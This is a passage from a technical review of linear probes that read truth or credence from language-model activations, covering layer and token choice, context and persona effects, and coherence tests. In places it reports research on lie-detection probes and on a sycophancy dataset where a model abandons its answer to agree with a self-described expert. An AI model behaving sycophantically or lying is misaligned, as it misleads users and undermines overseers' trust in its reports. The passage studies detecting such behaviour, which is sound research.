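### A search over layers, tokens and probe types

Ying and colleagues searched over several of these choices in Llama-3.3-70B. Their statements cover five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Most appear as the model's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact." They tried logistic regression, difference-of-means and linear discriminant analysis probes, and trained them on the last token's activation, the average activation over all tokens in the reply, or every token as a separate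 example.

The probe search ran in stages and did not test every combination of settings. The first stage ranked the stored layers by AUROC across domains, using logistic regression and token averaging. The second compared all the probe types and token choices at the five best layers, and the last tuned the penalty strength. The search selected layer 33, logistic regression and token averaging. For the other models, it kept logistic regression and token averaging and tuned only the layer.

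The search first picked the five layers that worked best with averaged activations, so it would have missed any layer that worked well only with the last token. The tests also used averaged activations for every probe, which favours probes trained on averages. Ying and colleagues justify testing on averages by its better performance, but their search doesn't show that averaging would beat reading the last token at its best layer.

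The chosen probes worked well across the five kinds of truth but scored close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues also plotted transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth layer by layer, and found two peaks in most models, one in the middle layers and one late. The best layer for ordinary facts may therefore not be the only good one to read from, or the best for every kind of falsehood.

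### Last token, full stop or average

Bao and colleagues read the last token because attention lets it draw on every earlier one. Most statements in this literature end in a full stop, so the last token is usually the full stop, which Marks and Tegmark preferred. The choice of punctuation mark seems to matter little. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon at the end of their question template with a full stop, the probe directions stayed very similar, especially in later layers.

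Although the last token can draw on the whole statement, the model may not have moved information about the statement's truth there by the layer that the probe reads. The last token is also a poor choice for text that the model writes itself. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the last token's activation is often corrupted because the model has started to drift or repeat itself. The paper uses the end of the first sentence as a stand-in for the token that states the answer, because that token is hard to find without already knowing the answer.

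Averaging avoids the need to choose a token, but it makes strong assumptions about where a belief sits. For a linear probe, the score of the average activation is the average of the token scores:

w·(h₁ + … + h_T) / T = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_T) / T.

Averaging over tokens assumes that one direction means the same thing at every token and that every token should count equally. But the first six of the eight tokens in the Paris sentence come before "France", so their activations can't encode a credence in the finished statement.

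Suppose those six tokens score 0 and "France" and the full stop score 2 each, so the average is 0.5. A probe trained on sentences like this could make up for the dilution with weights four times as large, which gives a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. In a sixteen-token sentence that ends with the same two informative tokens, the average is 0.25 and the same probe gives 0.73. The longer sentence gets a lower reading even though the evidence at its end is equally strong.

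No single rule for choosing or combining tokens was best in every study. In Ying and colleagues' search, averaging over tokens worked best for truth. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token did better than max pooling, which takes the largest value over all the tokens, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content.

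### Averaging over layers

Researchers also average over layers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, which they estimated by sampling 100 answers per question. Their "mean-pooled" activations are averaged over all layers at the last token of the question, not over tokens. In preliminary tests on validation data, this average did better than any single layer or max pooling over layers.

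Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so averaging activations over layers gives more weight to the output of early layers. In a model with 32 layers, Yang and colleagues average 33 vectors, including the initial one. Layer 1's output is included in 32 of them, so it has a weight of 0.97 in the average. The output of layer 16 has a weight of 0.52, and that of layer 32 has a weight of 0.03.

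Yang and colleagues' probes had the lowest error on most of the seven test sets for two of the three models, but they were much less reliable outside their training domain. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on competition mathematics had an average squared error of 0.86 on hard factual questions, while random numbers between 0 and 1 had an error of 0.31. The probes predict whether the model will succeed on a question, which is different from its credence in a statement.

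*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate probe at each layer and only then averages the scores, so each layer can have its own truth direction. On six models and four benchmarks, three of which test whether a given statement is true, this method had the highest AUROC of those compared in 23 of 24 cases. It also beat using a single layer selected on the training data. Replacing equal weights with fitted ones raised AUROC by at most 0.72 percentage points, because the differences between layers added little information to the average.

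### Instruments or stages

Readings from different layers may disagree because each layer measures the same credence with its own error. In that case, averaging them should reduce the error. But an early reading may instead accurately measure an intermediate result of the model's computation, and including it in an average would then distort the result.

The reversed readings in the early layers fit the subtotals explanation better. Random error pushes AUROC towards 0.5, whereas an AUROC near 0 requires a systematic cause, such as a probe that responds to whether a city and a country belong together. Probes also begin to work earlier for simple facts than for arithmetic, and earlier for simple statements than for compound ones, which fits the same explanation. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that the truth directions for statements with and without added context were almost perpendicular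 in early layers and closest in the middle ones.

The evidence on simple facts points to a mixture, in which the model forms its judgement in stages up to about the middle layers and the later layers roughly repeat it. Guo and colleagues found that averaging across layers helped and that the layers' information overlapped. These results seem to favour treating the layers as separate measurements of the same credence, but averaging would also work well if the later layers were repeating a judgement the model had already finished. Each layer's activation also contains the previous layer's, so readings from layers 20 and 21 are closer to one measurement repeated than to two separate measurements.

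A sharper test would be to train probes at every layer on both affirmative and negated statements, apply them all to the same new statements, and check what predicts the differences between layers. If the layers behave like instruments, the differences should be unrelated to a statement's polarity, its length or the number of steps needed to check it. If they are stages, the differences should depend on these properties and disappear at later layers for statements that need more steps. Poulis and colleagues' AUROC values already show the second pattern for whole sets of statements, but AUROC doesn't show whether the probe output for a single statement changes between, for example, layers 14 and 20.

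Even if the layers are stages, the final ones prepare the prediction of the next token, so the last layer isn't the obvious place to read the result. Ying and colleagues found that probe performance peaked at intermediate layers and then declined, more sharply in models without instruction training. The best layer to read would come after the model has evaluated the statement and before it starts preparing the next prediction, and that layer differs between statements. At layer 12, the model can already separate true from false statements about cities, but the AUROC for one-operation equations is only about 0.65. A researcher could read each statement at its own best layer, but then the credences in "The city of Paris is in France", "37 + 15 = 52" and the two joined by "and" might come from three different layers, and the method wouldn't ensure that they obey the rules of probability.

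## How the reading changes with the prompt and the surrounding text

The text before a statement can change the probe's reading of it even when the probe, layer and token position are fixed, because attention lets the activation at the end of the statement depend on any preceding instruction, premise or conversation. Some of these shifts are errors, but others should occur in a good readout.

### Three explanations of a shift

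One explanation is that the extra text changes the activation in ways unrelated to truth, and part of that change lies along the probe's direction.

The reading can also change because the surrounding text adds new evidence. Someone who reads that a town lies on the Seine has reason to raise their credence that it is in France, so a higher reading would be correct. In probability theory, the credence in a hypothesis and the credence in it given a premise are separate quantities and can differ without conflict.

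The remaining explanation is that the surrounding text changes what the reading measures. After a paragraph in Darwin's voice, the reading may track what Darwin believed. Bao and colleagues similarly distinguish factual correctness from faithfulness to a supplied text. A summary that repeats a false claim from its source is faithful but incorrect.

The explanations make different predictions about what each kind of text does to the reading.

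| Text before the statement | Wording noise | New evidence | Change in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | Shifts | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A sentence on an unrelated subject | Shifts | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A sentence that supports the statement | Shifts about as much as after irrelevant text | Rises | Rises if the reading now follows the text |
| A speaker who rejects the statement without giving reasons | Shifts regardless of the speaker's view | Falls slightly at most | Falls sharply |

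Adding irrelevant text to the prompt tests for noise from wording. Telling whether added text supplies new evidence or changes the question requires a text that sets up a point of view without arguing for it. Even that test is imperfect, because what a speaker says can itself be evidence.

Estimates of how much a prompt's wording affects the reading vary widely. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests probes that detect lies from the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) was 0.82 when the question was whether the model had lied. It was 0.79 for both of the other questions, whether the model had been honest and whether the answer was truthful. The best wording differed from model to model.

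The effect was much larger in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). In five models, an honesty direction trained on questions in their original wording had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on such questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Swapping individual words lowered the AUROC as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If the wording only added noise, more rewording should have lowered it further, so the direction had probably picked up something peculiar to the original questions. Neither study tested probes for the truth of plain statements, so both are only a rough guide to how such probes behave.

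An instruction can also change the reading by changing what the model computes. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the probe's direction and can help probes generalize to other kinds of factual statements. The instruction contains no evidence about Paris, but it may make the model evaluate whether the sentence is true instead of only processing the text.

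### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues tested truth probes with relevant and irrelevant premises on two datasets. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions. In one item, the question is what the main function of a tree's trunk is, and the options are air and support. The premises state that a trunk is a part that supports the tree and that providing support is a kind of function. The hypothesis is that "support" is the correct answer, which the model may be able to judge without the premises. SNLI's sentences describe pictures, which the model isn't given. The premise "Four children are playing in some water" implies that the children are wet, but without it the model has no basis for judging whether they are.

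Each hypothesis appeared in five settings:

- with no premise;
- after its premises, each followed by "is correct";
- after the same premises, each followed by "is incorrect";
- after premises made of random letters;
- after premises on another subject.

The hypothesis also came in two versions, one ending in "correct" and the other in "incorrect", and the reading combines the probe's outputs for the two versions in the same way as CCS.

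Schouten and colleagues mainly compared logistic regression, mass-mean and contrast-consistent reflection (CCR) probes. CCR is an unsupervised method related to CCS that looks for a plane in which the two activations of each pair mirror each other. They equalised the variance of the probes on hypotheses without premises. This removes differences in overall confidence but not in how strongly each probe responds to a premise.

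The table shows average readings for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank. The probes were trained on hypotheses without premises, and each reads from the layer where it is most accurate. An entailed hypothesis follows from its premises, and a contradicted one conflicts with them.

| Probe and layer | Accuracy | Entailed, premises "correct" | Entailed, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted, premises "correct" |
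|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCR, layer 14 | 63% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CCS, layer 19 | 71% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Mass-mean, layer 19 | 89% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression, layer 16 | 93% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Without premises, every probe averaged 0.49 or 0.50, with the same spread. Adding premises moved every probe in the direction the evidence supports, but by very different amounts, so the same entailed hypotheses averaged 0.55 on one probe and 0.78 on another. The choice of layer doesn't explain this gap, because logistic regression at layer 14 still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.55 for CCR.

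A weak probe may explain more of the difference between readings, since CCR was right only 63% of the time. In Llama-2-13B, the three main probes were 93% or 94% accurate, and their average readings for entailed hypotheses were 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. This is some evidence that readings converge as probes improve, although probes with similar averages can still disagree about single hypotheses.

### Four consistency errors

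To measure how much irrelevant text matters, Schouten and colleagues first define the premise effect, which is the reading after the affirmed premises minus the reading with no premise. They then define four errors, each as a multiple of that effect:

- **Scrambled-premise error:** the size of the shift caused by random letters.
- **Unrelated-premise error:** the size of the shift caused by premises on another subject.
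- **Face-value error:** how far negated premises move the reading in the same direction as affirmed ones. A model that takes the text at its word should have an error of 0, because denying a supporting premise should not raise the hypothesis.
- **Own-judgement error:** the size of the gap between the readings after affirmed and after negated premises. A model that relies on its own view of the premise should have an error of 0, because its view doesn't depend on what the text claims.

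A scrambled-premise error of 1 means that random letters move the reading as much as the real premises do. The face-value and own-judgement errors sum to at least 1 for any probe, so they can't both be 0. For example, logistic regression gives average readings of 0.50 with no premise, 0.59 after negated premises and 0.78 after affirmed ones. The premise effect is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28, so the face-value error is (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.28 = 0.32 and the own-judgement error is (0.78 − 0.59) / 0.28 = 0.68, which sum to 1.

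The two errors for irrelevant text on EntailmentBank were large.

| Source of the reading | 7B, scrambled | 7B, unrelated | 13B, scrambled | 13B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Mass-mean, trained without premises | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| CCR, trained without premises | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
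| Mass-mean, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CCR, trained with premises | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| The model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 1.18 |

For probes trained without premises, random letters often moved the reading as much as relevant premises did, as we would expect from wording noise. In the larger model, random letters moved it more than the premises did, even though the model's three probes agreed on the averages. So probes can agree with one another and still all be sensitive to irrelevant text. The last row suggests that the problem isn't only in the probes, because the model's answers shifted in much the same way.

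The ratios probably overstate the noise, though. The own-judgement error for logistic regression is 1.36 in the published results but 0.68 when computed from the average readings, probably because the published figure averages a ratio over individual hypotheses. That ratio is very large wherever the real premises hardly moved the reading. Schouten and colleagues leave out the most extreme values, but this may not be enough. The scrambled and unrelated errors also measure only the size of a shift, so they don't show whether random letters push readings up, down or towards 0.5.

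Training with affirmed premises roughly halved the errors in the smaller model and raised CCR's average for entailed hypotheses from 0.55 to 0.86. But the premises may also change what the probe measures. Without them, the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of a hypothesis can differ only through what the model learned in training. Adding premises makes the versions also differ in whether they fit the preceding text, and a probe can learn that difference instead.

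On SNLI, logistic regression trained without premises gave entailed hypotheses 0.67 after affirmed premises and 0.71 after negated ones, which fits neither view of negation. Schouten and colleagues suspect a known flaw in SNLI, where the wording of the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. They also compared two versions of OLMo, another 7-billion-parameter model. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied a premise, so instruction training may lead a model to treat earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

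### Layers, and an intervention on the premise

Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama-2-7B at which a probe ignored the premises and still classified hypotheses better than chance. Such a layer might have let a researcher read the credence in a hypothesis on its own, and use another layer to read the credence given the premises.

For logistic regression, the layer with the lowest overall errors was layer 14, where accuracy was 92% instead of 93% and the scrambled-premise error fell only from 1.04 to 0.89. For CCS, the layer with the lowest errors had an accuracy of 34%, worse than guessing, so low consistency errors don't guarantee that a probe tracks truth.

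In a further experiment, they changed the activations of the premises instead of the text. At layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations of the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each premise, and of the full stop that follows it, along each probe's direction. Each shift was as long as the distance between the average true and average false activations. When they shifted affirmed premises towards "false", entailed hypotheses lost up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted hypotheses gained. The directions from mass-mean and CCR had larger effects than the one from logistic regression.

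If attention only copied the added vector from the premise to the hypothesis, it would lower both kinds of hypothesis. Instead, the contradicted hypotheses gained while the others fell, which suggests that the model uses the premise's position along these directions when it evaluates the hypothesis. So at least part of the response to context is inference from the premises and not noise, although an effect of ten points leaves room for other mechanisms.

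### How context turns and stretches the truth vector

*How Context Shapes Truth* measures the same kind of change without fixing a probe. The experiment prompts a model to support or refute a claim and records the activation at the last token of the prompt. The claim's truth vector is the activation before the right verdict minus the activation before the wrong one. The vectors computed with and without relevant context can differ in angle and length.

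The four models have 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the claims range from fact-checked political statements to film plots. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle between the two vectors began to shrink around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it stayed large until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25. The angle never reached zero in any of the models. In later layers it mostly stayed constant, but it grew again in three of the models for political claims and for claims whose context contradicted what the model had learned in training.

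Context also tended to lengthen the vector, especially in the middle layers. At the final layer, the ratio of the squared lengths, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 across models and datasets.

A fixed probe can become less confident even when context makes the truth vector longer. Suppose that a probe points along the truth vector without context and scores a true statement at 1.5 and a false one at −1.5, which gives readings of 0.82 and 0.18. Context then makes the vector 10% longer and turns it by 60 degrees. The vector's component along the probe is now 1.1 × cos 60° = 0.55 times its old length. If the midpoint between the two scores stays at zero, the scores shrink to about 0.83 and −0.83, and the readings become 0.70 and 0.30. If the vector turned by more than 90 degrees, the true statement would get the lower reading.

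The experiment also tested five kinds of irrelevant context, including random letters, Wikipedia paragraphs and contexts that belonged to other claims. At Llama's final layer, context that contradicted the model's training knowledge turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than any irrelevant context did. This could mean that the model treated the text as new evidence, since a surprising text should change a credence more than noise does. It could also mean that the question had changed, and the vector now represents what the text says.

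But irrelevant text also had effects. For claims whose context agreed with the model's training knowledge, contexts taken from other claims turned Llama's vector about 10 degrees further than the relevant context did. Since an angle can't be negative, the irrelevant contexts must have turned it by at least about 10 degrees on average. Relevant context gave a length ratio of 1.34 for these claims, while random letters gave about 0.74, so the random letters pushed true and false closer together.

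These comparisons cover only the final layer, which is seldom the best one for a probe. The truth vector also reflects a difference in instructions, since one of its two activations follows an instruction to support the claim and the other an instruction to refute it. That difference is present with and without context, so it may make the two vectors look more alike. The angle between them also correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities that the models gave to "True" and "False", so a large angle doesn't necessarily mean a different answer.

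### From plain text to a chat template

Chat models receive messages in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show whose turn it is. In the role-playing study, Sturgeon and colleagues' plain-text probe largely kept its ranking in chat format. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama-3.3-70B, compared with about 0.98 for a probe trained and tested in the same format. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the template changes the offset but not the direction.

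If the template adds the same vector c to every activation, the score of a statement becomes w·(h + c) = w·h + w·c. The extra term is the same for all statements, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

(w·h₁ + w·c) − (w·h₂ + w·c) = w·h₁ − w·h₂.

The probabilities don't have this property. Let two statements score 1 and −1 in plain text and let the template lower both by 2.

| Format | Score of the first statement | Score of the second | Difference in scores | Probabilities | Difference in probabilities |
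|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Chat template | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0.27 and 0.05 | 0.22 |

The model may represent both statements exactly as before, but the first probability would now lead a user to bet against a statement they would previously have bet on. The statements' order and the difference between their scores stay the same, but the individual scores and probabilities change, and so does the difference in probabilities.

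All this holds only if the shift is the same for every statement. An AUROC of 0.92 is good evidence that the ranking mostly survives, but it is little evidence about scale. The result also depends on the layer. Between layers 24 and 30 of the same model, the plain-text probe ranked statements in chat format no better than chance, so correcting the offset could not fix it there. Yet layer 30 had the best average AUROC of layers 18 to 32 when probes were tested on unfamiliar plain-text datasets. Sturgeon and colleagues report several of their persona results from layer 30, which makes those results harder to interpret than the ones from layer 56.

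At layer 30, a system prompt that told the model to play a historical figure lowered the scores of every kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Simple truths | −2.38 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 |
| Falsehoods that the figure would have rejected | −1.88 |
| Falsehoods that people of the figure's era believed | −0.91 |

The drop for simple truths in the first row is probably mostly an offset rather than a loss of confidence, because obvious falsehoods fell almost as far. The era's own errors fell 0.97 less than other falsehoods. At layer 56, where the probe does work in chat format, this gap was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 figures. The gap fits a change in the question, since the prompt gives no evidence for the aether but does set up someone who believed in it. The change is only partial, because false claims from the era still scored far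 below true ones.

Instead of naming the figure, Sturgeon and colleagues also tried placing 32 questions and answers with biographical facts about the figure before the statement. In Llama, this produced a gap of 0.88. Facts about the other figures produced 0.67, and neutral facts, such as that Antarctica is the driest continent, produced 0.33 or 0.36, depending on the version. In Qwen 3 8B, the matching facts produced a gap of 1.18, while one set of neutral facts produced −0.16 and another −2.24. These gaps are differences between statements, so an offset common to all statements can't explain them. Irrelevant text can evidently shift some kinds of statement more than others, and comparing statements doesn't remove that part of the noise.

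### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied longer contexts, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a probe on the activation at the answer "Yes" or "No" to basic science and identity questions. For each question, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score, then summed the differences across questions. Both answers follow the same conversation, so a common offset cancels here too. A negative total means that the false answers scored as more factual overall.

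A short exchange in which the user declares that today is "opposite day" turned the total negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model considers appropriate, which is normally also the factual one. They therefore retrained it on questions with and without the exchange, so that its direction had to work in both cases.

Even the retrained probe's readings flipped in other conversations. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, or one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god, the readings flipped for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed about the same for general science questions. This happened whether Gemma wrote the replies itself or Lampinen and colleagues inserted a script written elsewhere. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

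If wording noise had caused the changes, the readings on the general questions would have changed too. The model could instead be treating the earlier turns as testimony, and so as new evidence. Someone updating on evidence would also discount a story labelled as fiction. But another of their experiments counts against this explanation. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the argument went on. The swings fit a readout that follows the current speaker better than someone weighing the arguments, who would not change their mind with each speaker. The chakra conversation, in which the model claims to be a god, is a cleaner test, because the right answer to consciousness questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed.

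A probe's reading can reverse while the activations still encode the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) covers a game in which the model answers an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. Probes trained only on truthful answers can't distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give. In the game, such probes read the correct answer at the middle layers and reversed only at later layers. The paper recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting the results beside those of probes refitted for each condition. If the fixed direction fails and a refitted one succeeds, the information is still present but encoded in a different direction. The paper also recommends choosing token positions by their role in the template, because the same token offset can fall on different parts of two templates.

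Refitting makes credences harder to read because each refitted probe has its own offset and scale. The researcher must also choose how to label the statements. In a conversation with Darwin, labeling "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" as false trains a probe for truth, while labeling it as true trains a probe for Darwin's opinion. Both probes may work well on the same activations. Writing the condition into the statement, as in "Given Darwin's physics, the aether transmits light waves", would at least make the intended question explicit.

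## Choosing a readout by accuracy, coherence or generality

Even after researchers decide what a reading should measure, such as truth and not Darwin's opinion, many layers, templates and probes could supply it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
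- **Coherence:** the readings obey logic and probability theory.
- **Uniformity:** one way of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on the representation when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein offer accuracy, coherence, generality and use as conditions for calling something a belief, and they treat all four as matters of degree. Researchers can check the first three from the readings alone, but testing for use usually means changing the activations and watching the output. Herrmann and Levinstein don't present these conditions as a procedure for picking a probe, but researchers could choose the readout that best meets any one of the first three.

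### Accuracy and the scoring rule

For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein measure accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which people expect to earn the most by announcing their real credence. The Brier score, for example, pays 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the announced credence. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to earn 0.79 by announcing 0.7, but only 0.75 by announcing 0.5 and 0.70 by announcing 1.

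They argue for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. They compare reading a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. The test statements must therefore be uncontroversial, and the model must very probably get them right. This excludes "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although researchers would like to know whether a model believes it.

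Requiring accuracy rules out readouts near chance but leaves many others. With 1,000 test statements, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap between Bürger and colleagues' two best probe families is little reason to choose one over the other.

The most accurate probe may also draw on information in the activations that the model never uses to form its own credence. A scoring rule elicits the credence of whoever is rewarded for a good score. Probe training uses the score to adjust the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged, so the probe learns to give the best estimate that can be made from the activations.

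Suppose a test set has 800 ordinary statements and 200 popular sayings, and 30% of the sayings are true. The model's credence in every saying is above 0.5, and its activations also contain a separate feature that marks popular sayings. One probe reads only the model's credence. Another also gives the saying feature a negative weight, which lowers the probe's output to below 0.5 for every saying without changing how it classifies ordinary statements.

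| Statements | Number | Correct, credence probe | Correct, probe with the extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Popular sayings | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 860 (86%) |

Choosing by accuracy selects the second probe, which contradicts the model on every saying. Testing on new statements doesn't help if they include sayings in the same proportion. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave out the sayings, because the model isn't likely to be right about them. But then both probes score 90%, so accuracy can't separate them. Choosing the test statements also requires an assumption about what the model believes, which is what the readout was meant to find out.

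### How much of the accuracy comes from the wording

A probe's high score may also come partly from the text of the statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. For Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, Garg trained classifiers on short strings of letters and words from the statements, without any language model activations.

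These classifiers were close to chance on most of the datasets, with accuracies of 46% on the locations of cities, 53% on companies, 62% on common claims and 65% on Spanish–English translations. On number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than"), they reached 99% and 97%, because the number words almost determine the label. Probes trained and tested on these comparisons therefore show little beyond what can be predicted from the text alone.

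Testing on a different dataset from the one used for training is more informative, because most wording cues don't carry over. The table compares the wording classifiers with the mass-mean probes that Marks and Tegmark published for Llama-2.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
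| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first two rows, the probes recover at least 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so wording of this kind can't explain their success. In the last row, the cue reverses between training and testing, and the wording classifier gets every statement wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe gets 93% of them wrong, as it would if it had learned much the same cue. The third row is harder to interpret because the 70-billion-parameter model's probe scores about as badly as the wording classifier, but Bürger and colleagues' polarity-dependent direction could cause the same failure even if the probe had memorised no wording.

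Garg's baseline is low. A classifier on letter and word strings doesn't capture the association between Paris and France, whereas a probe could score well by reading such associations from the activations. A richer description of the text would raise the baseline, which Garg acknowledges could shrink the probes' advantage. The baseline can expose a readout that relies on wording, but a readout that beats it may still track something other than truth.

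### Coherence and negated statements

Herrmann and Levinstein say a coherent readout should satisfy the probability axioms and give equal values to sentences with the same meaning. It should also be rich, meaning that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can apply these tests even to questions that nobody can answer. For example, a coherent readout's credences that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and that it has an odd number must sum to 1.

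Herrmann and Levinstein had already found that two early probing methods failed such tests. One was Azaria and Mitchell's supervised method, which was trained on datasets with almost no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt these probes on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes still did poorly when trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another subject.

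The other method was CCS, which they trained on pairs of a statement and its negation. The linear probes were almost perfectly coherent across negation. Their loss was between 0.002 and 0.004, so the two numbers in a pair typically summed to within about 0.06 of 1. But the probes were almost useless for telling true from false, with an accuracy between 53% and 56%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the better of the two labellings counts.

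Adding negations to the training data has since largely fixed the supervised method's failure. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that negation is easier to correct for than other properties that coincide with truth in the training statements.

### A large test of coherence

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested coherence on about 30 million pairs of statements. It used 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and the same three domains as the earlier relabelling experiment: city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. The main probe divides probability among the verdicts "true", "false" and "neither", the last being for statements about invented names. It reads every token of a statement and takes the highest score for each verdict. A calibration step similar to Platt scaling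 then turns the scores into probabilities.

They also wanted the credence in a statement P given another statement x, so they trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P." For the training labels, they used a rule from the logic of conditionals. If x is true or neither, the whole sentence has the same verdict as P, and if x is false, the verdict is "neither". Under this rule, the probabilities for P, for x and for the conditional fit together exactly when four conditions hold:

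- The conditional is no more likely to be true than P is.
- The conditional is no more likely to be false than P is.
- The conditional is at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false.
- The conditional is no more likely to be neither than the chance that x is false plus the chance that P is neither.

Suppose the probes give these values:

| Sentence | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
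| P | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Given x, P | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The second condition fails because 0.04 is more than 0.02, and the fourth fails because 0.06 is more than 0.03 + 0.02. Changing the last row to 0.93, 0.02 and 0.05 would satisfy all the conditions. Dies and colleagues measure the distance from coherence as the root mean square, over all nine numbers, of the smallest change that does this. In this example the distance is at most 0.012.

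At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent in any model and domain. The second and fourth conditions failed most often. The pairs contain only statements P that the probe classifies as true and statements x that it doesn't classify as false, so the limits in these two conditions are often close to 0, and a small amount of misplaced probability violates them. The incoherence was much less severe when measured by the typical distances.

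| Domain | Median distance from coherence | Typical stability | Rank agreement between two estimates of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.015 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Medical treatments | 0.052 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Word definitions | 0.062 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Dies and colleagues conclude that the measured probabilities are approximately coherent. The distances are small, but the test is lenient. A readout that ignored x and gave "Given x, P" the same three numbers as P would always satisfy the first, second and fourth conditions. It could break only the third, and only when the probability that x is false exceeds the probability that P is neither. A small distance therefore doesn't show that a readout handles conditional credences correctly.

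The test also covers only one pair at a time, and a set of statements can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. Suppose a readout gives credence 0.5 to each of three statements and 0 to any two of them being true together. Each pair is coherent, because exactly one of the two statements could be true. But the three credences sum to 1.5, and they can sum to at most 1 if no two of the statements can be true together. Dies and colleagues note that their results don't establish coherence across all of a model's beliefs.

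### Stability, and what survives a change of method

The stability column in the table measures how well a belief holds up given other statements. Dies and colleagues define the stability of P as the share of statements x, among those the probe doesn't classify as false, for which the credence in P given x stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest "true" probability among the statements the probe classifies as true. In their example, a model gives equal credence to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, so its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

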